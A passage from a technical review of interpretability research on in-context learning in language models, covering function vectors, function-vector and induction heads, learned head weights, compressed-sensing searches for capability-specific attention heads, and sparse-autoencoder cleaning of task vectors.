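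The scoring was generous. The experimenters added the vector again at each new token and counted a success if the right word appeared anywhere in the next five tokens. The French vector sometimes made GPT-J continue in French after translating the word. The vector may therefore contain something broader than "translate this word", such as a push towards French, although adding it at every step would encourage the model to continue in French anyway.

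Together these tests show that function vectors work well beyond the prompts they came from, but not that the vector is the same for every format. Opiełka and colleagues extracted nearly orthogonal vectors from open-ended and multiple-choice prompts, which suggests that the vector changes with the format.

When Todd and colleagues projected the capitals vector through GPT-J's output layer, they got generic answers such as "Moscow", "Paris" and "London". But when they added the vector to a prompt about South Africa, the opening tokens of "Pretoria", "Johannesburg" and "Durban" gained the most, and "London" gained much less. If the vector only made the same capitals more likely for every query, this pattern would not appear, so later layers must have combined the vector with the query. Johannesburg and Durban are not capitals, which suggests that the vector specified the relation only loosely,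 at least for this query.

### Function-vector heads and induction heads

Before function vectors, the leading explanation of in-context learning was the induction head. An induction head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, and makes that token more likely to come next. If a text contains "Harry Potter" and later "Harry", the head attends to "Potter" and raises its probability. Such a head can copy and continue patterns without a task vector.

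Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 families, with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. To score a head for induction, they gave the model a sequence of 50 random tokens twice in a row and measured the head's attention to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence. Their function-vector score was the average indirect effect. They classed the top 2 per cent of heads on each score as induction heads and function-vector heads respectively.

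The groups of function-vector heads and induction heads had no heads in common in seven of the models, and overlapped by 5 to 15 per cent in the rest. In most models, though, function-vector heads were at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction scores, and induction heads ranked similarly high for function-vector scores. Todd and colleagues had found something similar in GPT-J, where three of the top ten function-vector heads also had fairly high induction scores.

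This relationship makes a simple ablation misleading. When Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads, accuracy with ten demonstrations fell by more than it did when they removed random heads. They then repeated the experiment with induction heads and with function-vector heads, each time sparing any head in the other group's top 2 per cent. In models with more than a billion weights, removing induction heads now reduced accuracy about as little as removing random ones, while removing function-vector heads still reduced it severely. The gap grew with model size. In the smallest model, with 70 million weights, removing either group had similar effects.

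These ablations add evidence of necessity to the evidence of sufficiency from inserting vectors. Yin and Steinhardt replaced each ablated head's output with its average over all their tasks, which keeps what the tasks have in common and removes what distinguishes them. The comparison between the two kinds of head is not quite even, because they chose function-vector heads for their effect on answers in few-shot prompts, and induction heads for where they attend in random text. It would be surprising if function-vector heads didn't matter more for few-shot accuracy. Yin and Steinhardt tested on different tasks from those used to score the heads, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

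Earlier work had pointed to induction heads partly because it defined in-context learning differently, as the fall in a model's prediction error between the 50th and the 500th token of ordinary text. On that measure, Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models with over 345 million weights, although the difference shrank as models grew.

The relative importance of function-vector heads and induction heads also depends on how a model is built. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) compared an ordinary model with one that gained layers during training and one that ran some of its layers repeatedly. In all three, removing function-vector heads hurt few-shot accuracy more than removing induction heads did. But the grown and looped models relied more on induction heads than the ordinary one did, and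 those heads eventually mattered more than function-vector heads for predicting later tokens in a text.

Yin and Steinhardt also tracked the heads through the training of seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many heads that became function-vector heads started with high induction scores, which declined as their function-vector scores rose, but no head changed from a function-vector head into an induction head.

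One explanation is that learning induction first helps the model learn the more effective mechanism. This fits the one-way change, but some function-vector heads never had a high induction score. Another is that function-vector heads combine induction with something else, and their induction scores fall as they gain other functions. If so, function-vector heads with little induction should be less important, but removing them did substantial harm. Yin and Steinhardt lean towards the first explanation but present both as conjectures. Preventing induction heads from forming during training would be a more direct test.

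### Learning a weight for every head

The function vector gives each chosen head a weight of one and every other head a weight of zero. This is crude, since some of the chosen heads matter more than others and some of the rest may contribute a little. Saglam, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Task Representations from In-Context Learning*, instead learned a weight for every head. They build a separate vector for each layer:

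v_ℓ(t) = ω_ℓ1 · ā_ℓ1(t) + ω_ℓ2 · ā_ℓ2(t) + … + ω_ℓJ · ā_ℓJ(t)

Each ā is a head's average output on good prompts, as before, and each ω is a learned weight, which can be negative. During training, the experimenters add the resulting vectors at every layer while the model processes shuffled prompts. They adjust the ω values by gradient descent, making repeated small changes that reduce the error, so that the right answer becomes more likely. The model's own weights stay fixed, so training on GPT-J involves learning only 448 numbers.

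Saglam and colleagues scored every query, including those that GPT-J got wrong with demonstrations. These are some of their zero-shot results, in per cent.

| Task | No vector | Function vector | Learned head weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 2.3 | 35.2 | 53.5 |
| English to French | 0.0 | 23.4 | 53.5 |
| Product to company | 0.0 | 29.3 | 66.4 |
| Sentiment | 0.0 | 0.0 | 10.9 |
| Find the location in a sentence | 6.6 | 37.9 | 27.3 |

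The learned weights gave the highest accuracy in 29 of 30 comparisons across 15 tasks, each tested with and without demonstrations. The exception was the location-finding task without demonstrations.

The improvement shows that a plain sum of ten heads leaves out useful information. It is less clear whether the model itself uses the learned combination. Training took about 120,000 steps per language task and used the correct answers, so it could have found any mixture of head outputs that happens to work. Saglam and colleagues found no meaningful pattern in the weights, so the weights offer little help in identifying which heads carry the task. Yang and colleagues' directly trained vectors are even further from the model's ordinary processing, because they need not be made of head outputs.

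Saglam and colleagues also wanted a method that works on numbers. For numeric tasks, they use a small GPT-2 model with 9.5 million weights, trained to infer a function from examples. The prompt lists inputs x, each a short list of numbers, with their outputs f(x), and the model has to predict the output for a new x. In the simplest case, f multiplies each number in x by a hidden coefficient and adds up the results.

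Shuffling the answers doesn't suit these tasks, so the experimenters disrupted the model with prompts longer than any it had seen in training, which raised its error. The function vector reduced the error somewhat on linear functions. In-context vectors, an alternative based on the main direction in which layer activations differ, increased it. The learned head weights kept the error close to its level at the model's training length, provided the weights were trained on moderately longer prompts (1.37 times as long for linear functions).

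This took 96 learned weights. LoRA, a common way to retrain a model by adding small matrices, used about 196,000 and brought no notable improvement. Saglam and colleagues conclude that their vector works by encoding the task rather than retraining the model. But the overlong prompts still contained plenty of correct pairs, so the vector may have restored the model's ability to use them without containing the function itself. LoRA's failure doesn't rule this out. A prompt with no useful pairs would be a stricter test.

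A comparison of the model's last hidden states on overlong prompts and on prompts of the familiar length suggests why the method works. For linear functions, the divergence between the two distributions was 1.10 with no vector, 0.65 with the function vector and 0.30 with the best learned weights. An effective vector seems to bring the model's final state close to the one that successful in-context learning produces.

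### Comparing whole output distributions

Kwon, Choi and Sohn (2026), in *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, turn a similar idea into a measure of quality. Accuracy depends only on whether the model's top answer is right. They argue that a vector meant to replace the demonstrations should reproduce all the probabilities that the demonstrations lead to. Their measure is

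d_NTP = the mean over queries of Σ P_icl(c) · log [P_icl(c) / P_tv(c)]

P_icl(c) is the probability of answer c when the prompt includes the demonstrations, and P_tv(c) is its probability when the task vector replaces them. The sum over the task's permitted answers is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions match and grows as they differ more.

Suppose a model given demonstrations assigns a film review probabilities of 0.90 for "positive" and 0.10 for "negative". One vector produces probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12, and another produces 0.60 and 0.40. Both vectors lead to the same answer, so accuracy doesn't distinguish them. The KL divergence, using natural logarithms, is about 0.002 for the first vector and 0.23 for the second.

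The measure doesn't require correct answers because it compares the model only with itself, so a faithful vector should also reproduce the model's mistakes. Kwon and colleagues tested four existing methods on four classification tasks in LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, using 20 sets of demonstrations. Accuracy tended to be higher when d_NTP was lower, and most correlations had an absolute value above 0.6. They calculated the correlations separately for each method, so these mainly show that the measure can be used to distinguish good sets of demonstrations from bad ones.

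They then designed a method to keep d_NTP low. It adds W·h_zs to h_zs, the final-layer hidden state from the zero-shot prompt. W is a matrix fitted on 256 unlabelled queries to predict how the demonstrations would change that hidden state. On eight classification tasks, LLaMA-3.1-8B averaged 63.5 per cent with no demonstrations and 82.7 with them. It averaged 75.5 with the new method, 70.8 with Hendel and colleagues' method, which overwrites a hidden state, and 66.8 with the function vector.

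The function vector may have performed poorly partly because of how Kwon and colleagues built and tested it. They used ten heads, whereas Todd and colleagues used 20 for Llama 2 7B, a model of similar size. Kwon and colleagues also scored only the permitted labels, so their metric didn't measure whether a vector steered the model towards the right kind of answer. A vector can therefore have a low d_NTP even if it leaves the model likely to produce something other than a permitted label.

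Kwon and colleagues also tried replacing the matrix with a single fixed vector, the average change that demonstrations make to the final hidden state. Accuracy fell to 55.7 per cent, which is worse than using no vector. No later layers remain to combine the fixed vector with the query, so it changes every query's hidden state in the same way. Because the matrix computes a separate change for each query, it carries out part of the task itself. Its close match to the full prompt is therefore little evidence about what an ordinary task vector contains.

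## Finding the heads by sparse recovery

Ranking heads by average indirect effect requires patching them one at a time, and Llama 2 70B has 5,120 of them. Most heads hardly affect any one task, so most of those runs provide very little information. Compressed sensing can avoid many of these runs. The experimenter changes many heads at once, repeats this with different random groups, and then calculates which few heads best explain the results.

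The mathematics of sparse recovery comes from signal processing. Candes and Tao (*Near Optimal Signal Recovery From Random Projections*, 2004) wanted to reconstruct medical images from far fewer scanner readings than usual. Donoho (*Compressed Sensing*, 2006) asked why we should measure every pixel of an image when compression will discard most of the data.

### Why a few mixed measurements can be enough

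Suppose a model has six attention heads, and ablating each one lowers accuracy by some unknown amount. Testing them separately takes six runs. Ablating them in groups of three could take only four:

| Heads ablated | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0.30 |
| 3, 4, 5 | 0.10 |
| 1, 4, 6 | 0 |
| 2, 5, 6 | 0.40 |

If the effects of the heads add up, these runs give four equations in six unknowns, which have infinitely many solutions. Least squares, a standard way to choose among them, takes the solution with the smallest sum of squares. This gives the six heads drops of about 0.02, 0.22, 0.07, −0.08, 0.12 and 0.07, so every head seems to matter a little. L1 minimisation instead takes the solution with the smallest sum of absolute values, which gives head 2 a drop of 0.30, head 5 a drop of 0.10, and the other heads none.

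No other solution has a sum as small as 0.40. Heads 2, 5 and 6 have to account for the 0.40 lost when all three were off, so if the sum is 0.40, heads 1, 3 and 4 must be zero. Ablating heads 1, 4 and 6 caused no loss, so head 6 must also be zero, and the remaining runs determine the values for heads 2 and 5.

This works only if few heads matter, which the experimenter has to assume. If the true drops were the six values from least squares, the four runs would have produced the same results as before, and L1 minimisation would wrongly have picked out two heads.

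The choice of groups matters too. Suppose heads 1 and 5 each cause a loss of 0.10. Every run then shows a loss of 0.10, because every group contains exactly one of them. Heads 2 and 4 would produce the same four results, and so would heads 3 and 6, so the results can't determine which pair is responsible.

Candès and Wakin (2008), in *An Introduction To Compressive Sampling*, call the two requirements sparsity and incoherence. Incoherence means, roughly, that each measurement mixes many of the unknowns. Candès and Romberg (2006), in *Sparsity and Incoherence in Compressive Sampling*, showed that for one family of measurements the number required is proportional to

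μ² · k · log N

N is the number of unknowns, k is the number of them that are nonzero, and μ² measures coherence on a scale from 1 to N. μ² is 1 if every measurement mixes all the unknowns evenly. In the worst case, a measurement picks out a single unknown, as ablating one head at a time does. Then μ² is N, and the formula does not guarantee any reduction in the number of measurements.

With well-mixed measurements, the number needed grows very slowly with N. Candes and Tao describe how L1 minimisation recovers a sparse vector exactly, with overwhelming probability, from a constant times k log N random measurements. A slightly sharper form is k log(N/k), and according to *Do log factors matter?* (2019), no stable method can use asymptotically fewer. The growth is logarithmic because each measurement can rule out a large share of the possible sets of heads, of which there are about nine trillion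 when choosing 5 heads out of 1,024. With k = 5, doubling the number of heads would raise k log(N/k) by only about 3.5.

Donoho also proved that choosing each measurement based on the results of earlier ones can reduce the worst-case error by at most a constant factor. This is surprising, since one would expect a search that closes in on the important entries to do much better than measurements fixed in advance.

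These guarantees depend on the measurement matrix Φ, which has one row for each of the M measurements. Candes and Tao require that, for every vector f with few enough non-zero entries,

½ · (M/N) · ‖f‖² ≤ ‖Φf‖² ≤ (3/2) · (M/N) · ‖f‖²

where ‖f‖² is the sum of the squared entries of f. The condition stops two different sparse vectors from producing the same measurements. The six-head design fails it. The difference between "heads 1 and 5" and "heads 2 and 4" is a vector with four non-zero entries, and all four runs measure it as zero. A further condition ensures that the sparse solution is also the one with the smallest L1 sum. Candes and Tao showed that random matrices satisfy both conditions if their entries follow a bell curve, or are +1 or −1 with equal probability. Donoho set out three similar conditions and proved that, for large problems, almost all matrices with randomly drawn columns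 meet them.

The small entries needn't be exactly zero. If their sizes fall off quickly enough, the error is about as low as if the experimenter had known in advance which entries were largest. Noise is a bigger problem. *Sharp thresholds for high-dimensional and noisy recovery of sparsity* analyses the Lasso, which adapts L1 minimisation to noisy data. It shows that in large problems with Gaussian measurements, the Lasso almost certainly identifies the non-zero entries when the number of measurements is just above a threshold, and almost certainly fails when it is just below.

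### Ablating random groups of heads

Bair and colleagues apply these ideas to attention heads in Llama and Qwen models trained to follow instructions. They treat the score of a model with some heads switched off as

y = β₀ + Φx + ε

where y holds the score from each run, β₀ is the score with every head intact, x holds the effect of ablating each head, and ε is everything that a simple sum leaves out. The procedure is as follows.

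1. Choose a score, such as accuracy on 100 questions from GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems.
2. Draw a matrix Φ of zeros and ones, with a row for each run and a column for each head. A one means that the run ablates that head. Typically 1 to 5 per cent of the entries are ones.
3. For each row, set the outputs of the chosen heads to zero and record the score.
4. Fit the Lasso: find the β₀ and x that minimise (1/2M) · ‖y − β₀ − Φx‖² + λ · Σ|x_j|.
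5. Take the five heads with the most negative coefficients, ablate them together, and measure accuracy on the full dataset and on unrelated tasks.

The constant λ sets how strongly the Lasso pushes coefficients towards zero. Bair and colleagues use 0.01, but the right value depends on the units of y and on how often each head is ablated. If the columns of Φ are nearly uncorrelated, the Lasso discards any head whose estimated effect is smaller than λ/[p(1 − p)], where p is the share of runs that ablate it. With p = 0.02 and λ = 0.01, this threshold is 0.51. That is about half a percentage point if the experimenter records accuracy as a percentage, but on a scale from 0 to 1 the Lasso would discard every head whose ablation lowers accuracy by less than 51 percentage points.

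If every entry of Φ is drawn independently and p is small, some heads may never be ablated, and the search would have no information about their effect. With 100 runs and p = 0.02, this would happen to about 13 per cent of heads. Bair and colleagues therefore prefer balanced masks, which ablate every head about equally often. They obtained the following drops, in percentage points, by ablating five heads in Llama 3.1 8B, with the number of runs in brackets.

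| Capability | Greedy search (5,120) | Each head once (1,024) | Random masks | Balanced masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths word problems | 55.4 | 47.9 | 39.5 (200) | 48.4 (100) |
| Programming | 20.0 | 17.0 | 9.4 (200) | 16.0 (200) |
| Swearing | 87.5 | 59.9 | 85.4 (400) | 85.4 (200) |
| Rhyming | 59.3 | 43.4 | 28.3 (100) | 34.5 (100) |

Greedy search tests all 1,024 heads, removes the one whose removal does the most damage, and repeats until it has removed five. It finds the most damaging set for every capability, but balanced masks come close on three of the four with a small fraction of the runs.

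For N = 1,024 and k = 5, the theoretical quantity k log(N/k) is about 27, before an unknown constant. Bair and colleagues used 100 runs for maths, which is roughly comparable. The theory doesn't strictly cover their masks, which are 2 per cent ones and so very different from an even mixture of +1 and −1, and they say only that it informally motivates the method. Each run switches off about 20 heads, and each head is off in only about two of the 100 runs. If those two runs were chosen at random for each head, nearly one head in five would share both with some other head, and no regression could separate the effects of the two heads. Ablating more heads at a time would bring the masks closer to an even mixture, but the model would soon stop working.

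The count of 100 runs also excludes the runs needed to choose the settings. Bair and colleagues recommend starting with 100, 200 and 300 masks at three ablation rates and keeping the combination whose heads do the most damage when ablated. Trying all nine combinations takes 1,800 runs if each uses new masks, which is more than testing each head once. The method does save runs for someone who already knows good settings or whose model has many more heads.

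### What the search found

Zeroing the outputs of five selected heads lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on GSM8K by 40.6 points on average across random seeds, from 78.5 per cent to about 38. In Qwen 2.5 7B the drop was 60.5 points, from 82.6 per cent to about 22. The average of four general benchmarks fell by only one point in both models. Zeroing five randomly chosen heads lowered Llama's GSM8K accuracy by about 6 points. Replacing the selected heads' outputs with their averages still lowered it by 36.3 points, so the drop isn't just the result of setting the outputs to an unnatural value.

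In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the heads found with GSM8K also lowered accuracy on a separate test of plain arithmetic by 60.2 points, which suggests that these heads are used for mathematics in general and not just for one dataset. The smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, is an exception. Removing its GSM8K heads cut its accuracy on GSM8K by over two-thirds but lowered its accuracy on arithmetic by only about 2 points.

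The search also returns heads that have little to do with the task. Bair and colleagues call them universal heads, because removing one damages many tasks at once. Removing one in the second layer of Llama 3.1 8B lowered scores by 81 points on maths, 63 on programming and 38 on the general benchmarks. Without it, the model repeated a sentence of its reasoning on word problems, and answered every programming question in one dataset with a function that tests for prime numbers. Such heads seem to keep the model coherent, and accuracy on a single task can't distinguish them from heads that do the task.

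Bair and colleagues removed the universal heads from their lists before measuring how specific the remaining heads were. This is sensible, but it makes the small drops on general benchmarks less impressive, because they had excluded the heads most likely to cause large drops. Averaging also hides some of the damage. In Qwen 2.5 7B, removing the programming heads lowered the average score on the general benchmarks by 3.7 points, but accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, fell by about 9 points.

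Some heads seem to serve a question format, such as multiple choice, rather than a subject. In Llama 3.2 3B, ablating a single head in the first layer reduced accuracy to about chance on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and on three multiple-choice tests of hazardous knowledge. Accuracy on most other tasks hardly changed. A researcher who searched using only the biology test could easily have mistaken this head for one specific to biology.

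Bair and colleagues' maths results don't support their suggestion that capabilities are more localised in larger models. Removing five heads reduced maths accuracy by 69 per cent of its original value in Llama 3.2 1B, 62 per cent in the 3B model and 52 per cent in Llama 3.1 8B. Among the Qwen models, the relative drop was largest in the 7B model and about the same in the 14B model as in the 3B.

The exact list of heads is not very stable. Bair and colleagues compared the search with testing each head of Llama 3.1 8B once. With 100 runs, the search recovered on average half of the two most important heads, a third of the top five and a fifth of the top ten. With 300 runs, these figures rose to 67, 53 and 27 per cent. They explain that only two heads matter much for maths, together accounting for a drop of about 35 points, so the rest of any list is largely noise. This explains the low recall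 of the top ten better than it explains why 100 runs missed one of the top two on average.

### Testing whether the effects add up

The regression assumes that ablating two heads together reduces performance by the sum of the reductions from ablating each alone. Bair and colleagues justify this assumption by the success of the search. That success shows that the selected heads matter, but a search could find the strongest heads while getting most of their interactions wrong.

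Backup heads are the clearest problem. Suppose that heads A and B can each do the same job, so that ablating either one costs nothing and ablating both costs D. When A is off, B is also off in a share p of the runs, so A appears to cost pD on average. The regression coefficient is exactly this in the long run:

coefficient of A = Cov(D·a·b, a) / Var(a) = D · p²(1 − p) / [p(1 − p)] = pD

Here a and b are 1 when the head is off and 0 otherwise. With D at 40 points and p at 0.02, each head gets a coefficient of 0.8 points, which would be hard to notice. In practice, the result is usually worse, because a pair of heads is off together in only 0.04 per cent of runs, so a search with 100 runs has about a 4 per cent chance of including such a run. Testing heads one at a time would miss the pair.

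The method has much less trouble with the opposite case, where the model needs both A and B, so that ablating either or both lowers performance by D. Each head then gets a coefficient of (1 − p)D, or 39.2 points. The search finds both easily, although it predicts nearly twice the actual drop from ablating them together. So at low ablation rates the method is good at finding heads the model can't do without, but poor at finding redundant ones.

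In *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) measured how well the sum of heads' separate effects predicts a model's output. They adapted a general method from *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (Shah, Ilyas and Madry, 2024), which ablates random sets of a model's components and fits a linear regression to the results. Kim and colleagues asked ten models to name the main object in a picture while stopping random groups of heads from passing on information about the picture. They then predicted the correct word's score from which heads were still intact.

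The linear model explained more than 77 per cent of the variation on average in every model. Ablating heads one at a time was much less informative. In 80 per cent of cases in LLaVA-1.5-7B, no single head accounted for more than 5 per cent of the difference in score. These results are encouraging for regression on random groups, but the task was naming an object, which is simpler than solving a word problem, and a word's score changes more smoothly than accuracy does. A linear model that fits random groups well may still predict poorly for the selected heads, because a random group would almost never contain all the most important ones.

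Kim and colleagues also found signs of redundancy, meaning that other heads could do the same job as the ones switched off. Switching on a fairly small set of heads restored 80 per cent of the score, but they had to switch off a much larger set to bring the score below 20 per cent. The difference in size between the two sets was greater in larger models.

*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) includes interactions between heads in the calculation. It fits a series of small decision trees to the results of random ablations, then extracts the effects of single heads and of groups from the trees. The paper tests the method on Llama 3.1 8B with multiple-choice questions on US history, using the 96 heads of three neighbouring layers at a time. Given the same 5,000 random ablations, ProxySPEX chose better heads to keep than the Lasso did in early, middle and late layers. Interactions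 between heads in the same layer accounted for a markedly larger share of the effect in deeper layers.

So the effects don't simply add up, at least when many heads are missing. Butler and colleagues switched off about half of the 96 heads in each run. Bair and colleagues switched off only a few per cent of the whole model, which makes interactions less likely to appear. In the notation above, raising p from 0.02 to 0.5 multiplies the visible effect of a backup head by 25.

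Bair and colleagues also compared the two methods directly on GSM8K. Disabling the five heads their method found after 300 runs lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score by 41.1 points, and disabling the five that ProxySPEX found after 500 runs lowered it by 41.9. The comparison isn't very informative, because they gave ProxySPEX a tenth of the runs that Butler and colleagues had used, to save computing time. They also limited it to 96 heads, in layers that include the two most important ones for maths, while their own method searched all 1,024. The result does show that finding a few dominant heads doesn't require modelling interactions, though this is the case that the Lasso handles best.

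Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) later used the method in *See What I See, Know What I Think*, with mixed results. One copy of Qwen3-4B read a question and passed its stored attention data to another copy, which also saw the question. They used 200 random ablations to rank the model's 1,152 heads, then deleted the stored data for all but the highest-ranked groups of heads. With 50 of 288 groups kept, the second copy solved 87.6 per cent of GSM8K problems, compared with 60.5 per cent with 50 random groups. With 10 kept, the ranking did no better than chance. Chen and colleagues call the additive model a ranking heuristic and point out that many of the lower-ranked heads had coefficients at or near zero, so their order partly depended on how the code broke ties. The experiment also isn't a pure test of the regression, because they ranked heads by ablating their outputs but tested the ranking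 by deleting stored data.

### Ablation and patching select different heads

The five heads for a capability are necessary for it but not sufficient. For maths, there is also some evidence about what the heads do. Bair and colleagues note that Nikankin and colleagues had already studied arithmetic in Llama 3.1 8B and identified the same two main heads. One tends to attend to the first number in a calculation and the other to the second.

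This points to execution, because a head that retrieves the 37 in "37 + 25" supplies a number for this particular sum, which the model would need even if something else had already specified that the task is addition. Function-vector heads in GPT-J instead attend mostly to the answers in the demonstrations. Where a head attends doesn't fully determine what it does, but the contrast fits a division between heads that work out the task and heads that apply it.

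It also explains why patching could overlook the heads for arithmetic. A function vector is built from heads' average outputs, and for a head that retrieves the first number, that average blends the first numbers from all the prompts. Patching that average into a run on "37 + 25" would not supply 37 and might erase it, so the head would get a low or negative average indirect effect even though it is essential.

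The two ways of selecting heads should therefore disagree in predictable ways:

| What the head does | Ablating it | Patching in its average output |
|---|---|---|
| Signals the task, with no backup | Large drop | Large gain |
| Signals the task, with a backup | Little change | Possibly a large gain |
| Retrieves part of the query | Large drop | No gain, or a loss |
| Keeps the output coherent | Large drop on many tasks | Little change, because it already works |

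These expectations are based on how the interventions work. The actual overlap is unknown because Bair and colleagues did not calculate average indirect effects for their heads. Yin and Steinhardt's ablations show that heads selected by patching can be necessary as a group, but this doesn't mean that an ablation search would find them. Many of the capabilities that Bair and colleagues studied also don't depend on demonstrations. For example, they tested swearing with plain requests, such as one for five popular swear words. A list of heads from ablation is a poor starting point for extracting a task vector, because it can mix heads that identify the task with heads that carry it out.

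### A version for task vectors

The same mathematics could select heads by what they add. Instead of removing random groups of heads from a working run, the experimenter would patch them into a run that lacks the task:

1. Average each head's output over good prompts for the task, as for a function vector.
2. Take a fixed set of zero-shot prompts and draw a matrix Φ in which a one means that the run patches in that head's average output.
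3. Run the prompts once for each row and record the gain in the score of the right answer, averaged over the prompts.
4. Fit the Lasso to the gains and keep the set A of heads with the largest positive coefficients.
5. Sum the average outputs of the heads in A and test the resulting vector on new queries.

This variant appears to be untested. The nearest work, *Scaling sparse feature circuit finding for in-context learning* (2025), breaks finished task vectors into a few learned features but doesn't search for the heads that produce them.

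Sparse recovery would probably save fewer runs here than it does for ablation, relative to testing each head separately, because function vectors use more heads. Bair and colleagues needed 100 runs to find five heads, which is about 3.8 times k log(N/k). At the same multiple, finding ten of GPT-J's 448 heads would take about 140 runs, and finding 100 of the 5,120 in Llama 2 70B would take about 1,500. Both are around a third of the runs needed to patch each head separately.

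A stronger reason to try it is that some heads may work only together. In a zero-shot prompt, the right answer often starts with a probability near zero, and one head may be too weak to change that. Random groups would sometimes include several useful heads at once. But if two heads had an effect only as a pair, each would again get a coefficient of just p times their joint gain, where p is now the patching rate instead of the ablation rate. The patching rate should therefore be as high as the model tolerates.

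That has an upper limit. Patching overwrites whatever a head would have contributed, including information about the query. Heads that retrieve the query should therefore get negative coefficients, which could help separate them from heads that signal the task. But if a run overwrites too many query-retrieving heads, the model will lack the information about which word to work on, and even a perfect task signal won't produce the answer. Patching a later head also fixes its output, so an earlier head can't affect the answer through it, and the regression will underestimate the earlier head.

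In a zero-shot prompt, a head can also get a positive coefficient just by indicating what kind of answer to give. Starting from prompts with shuffled answers would avoid this.

An experimenter could check the regression by using it to predict the gain from random groups of heads left out of the fit. A poor prediction would mean that the heads interact too strongly for their coefficients to be trusted. The experimenter would also need to compare the vector with the sum of an equal number of randomly chosen heads, and with the ordinary function vector for the same task. If it matched the function vector while using different heads, that would suggest that several groups of heads can each supply the task, and that a single list of function-vector heads oversimplifies where the task comes from.

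## Breaking a task vector into sparse features

We can know which heads produce a task vector without knowing what the vector contains, and projecting it onto the vocabulary often gives a jumble of tokens. The vector would be easier to interpret as a sum of a few directions, each with a meaning that people can check against real text. Finding those directions is another sparse recovery problem, this time over entries in a large dictionary instead of attention heads.

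### Sparse autoencoders

The dictionary comes from a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild each of a language model's hidden states from a few features. The approach relies on the superposition hypothesis. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the idea that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction. Each hidden state is then a sum of only a few of these directions.

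An encoder converts the hidden state x into a list of feature activations f, and a decoder converts the list back into an approximation x̂:

f = σ(W_enc · x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec · [f ⊙ H(f − t)] + b_dec

The matrices W and the constant offsets, or biases, b are learned in training. The function σ typically sets negative values to zero. H is 1 where a feature exceeds its threshold t and 0 elsewhere, so multiplying by it entry by entry (⊙) removes the weak features. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature.

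The standard training loss is the average over many hidden states of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ · ‖f‖₁

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second is the L1 penalty used in the Lasso, which pushes most features to zero. Korznikov and colleagues used dictionaries of 73,728 features for Gemma 2 2B, 32 times the length of the model's hidden state. Researchers don't specify what the features should mean, and usually work it out afterwards from the passages that activate each feature most strongly.

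In *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on web text for all 18 layers of Gemma 1 2B, a small open model from Google. They then tried to decompose task vectors for 23 tasks, including translation, antonyms, verb forms and facts about places and people.

### Why the encoder misreads a task vector

The obvious method, feeding the task vector to the encoder, activated more than ten features on average, most of them irrelevant to the task. The vector rebuilt from these features was noticeably worse at making the model do the task. Kharlapenko and colleagues attribute this partly to averaging. The encoder was trained on individual hidden states, but a task vector is the mean of the hidden states at many arrows across many prompts, so it doesn't resemble any one of them.

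Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, identified two further problems. The first was that the decomposition mostly reflected the encoder's biases. They studied a vector for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) in the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B, made by subtracting the model's average activation on one set of answers from its average on another. The most active feature had a value of 95.04 when they fed this vector to the encoder, and 89.06 when they fed in a vector of zeros. The second most active feature was also the same for both inputs.

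This happens because hidden states share a large common component, which the biases are trained to offset. Subtraction removes that component, but the biases still try to offset it. Scaling the vector up doesn't restore the component. A task vector averaged from whole hidden states keeps it, so it should be affected less. A function vector, which is a sum of a few heads' outputs, could be affected more.

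The other problem is that feature activations can't be negative. Mayne and colleagues found that 51.2 per cent of the features active on either set of answers were stronger on the set they subtracted, so the vector should contain those features with a minus sign. The encoder sets them to zero instead, and it may also activate unrelated features that happen to point in the opposite direction.

### Task vector cleaning

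Kharlapenko and colleagues solved the practical problem by choosing features for their effect on the model's answers. Their algorithm, task vector cleaning, works as follows in Gemma 1 2B:

1. Average the hidden states at the arrows after layer 12, using prompts with 16 demonstrations. This is the task vector.
2. Feed it to the encoder and use the resulting activations as starting weights w, one for each feature.
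3. Decode w into a vector and add it at the arrow in 24 zero-shot prompts.
4. Compute the loss L(w) = L_NLL(w) + λ · ‖w‖₁, where L_NLL is the average negative log-probability of the right answer.
5. Adjust w by gradient descent to reduce L, and repeat from step 3. The autoencoder and the language model stay fixed.
6. Stop when the number of non-zero weights has not changed for 50 steps, then test the vector on 24 other pairs.

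If λ is zero, the algorithm only optimizes the probability of the right answers. As λ grows, a feature has to improve the predictions more to keep its weight. Values of λ between 0.001 and 0.025 removed many features while leaving performance mostly intact. A run on Gemma 1 2B takes 100 to 200 steps, or less than a minute.

Cleaning removed 50 to 80 per cent of the active features while keeping the vector's effect on the loss. This held in Gemma 1 2B, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and Microsoft's 3.8-billion-weight Phi-3 Mini. The cleaned vector often worked better than the original. Kharlapenko and colleagues also tried inference-time optimisation, which selects a few features that add up to the task vector. It rarely improved on the original vector and almost always did worse than cleaning.

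### Execution features and detection features

The cleaned vectors contained what Kharlapenko and colleagues call task-execution features. In ordinary web text, these features become active just before the text completes an instance of the task. The antonym feature, for example, is active on "and" in "hot and cold", before "cold" appears.

They also found task-detection features, which are active on the token that completes the task. They noticed these while tracing the model's circuits, then extracted them by cleaning vectors taken from the demonstrations' answers at layer 11. The table shows what percentage of each kind's total activation falls on each part of a few-shot prompt, averaged over tasks.

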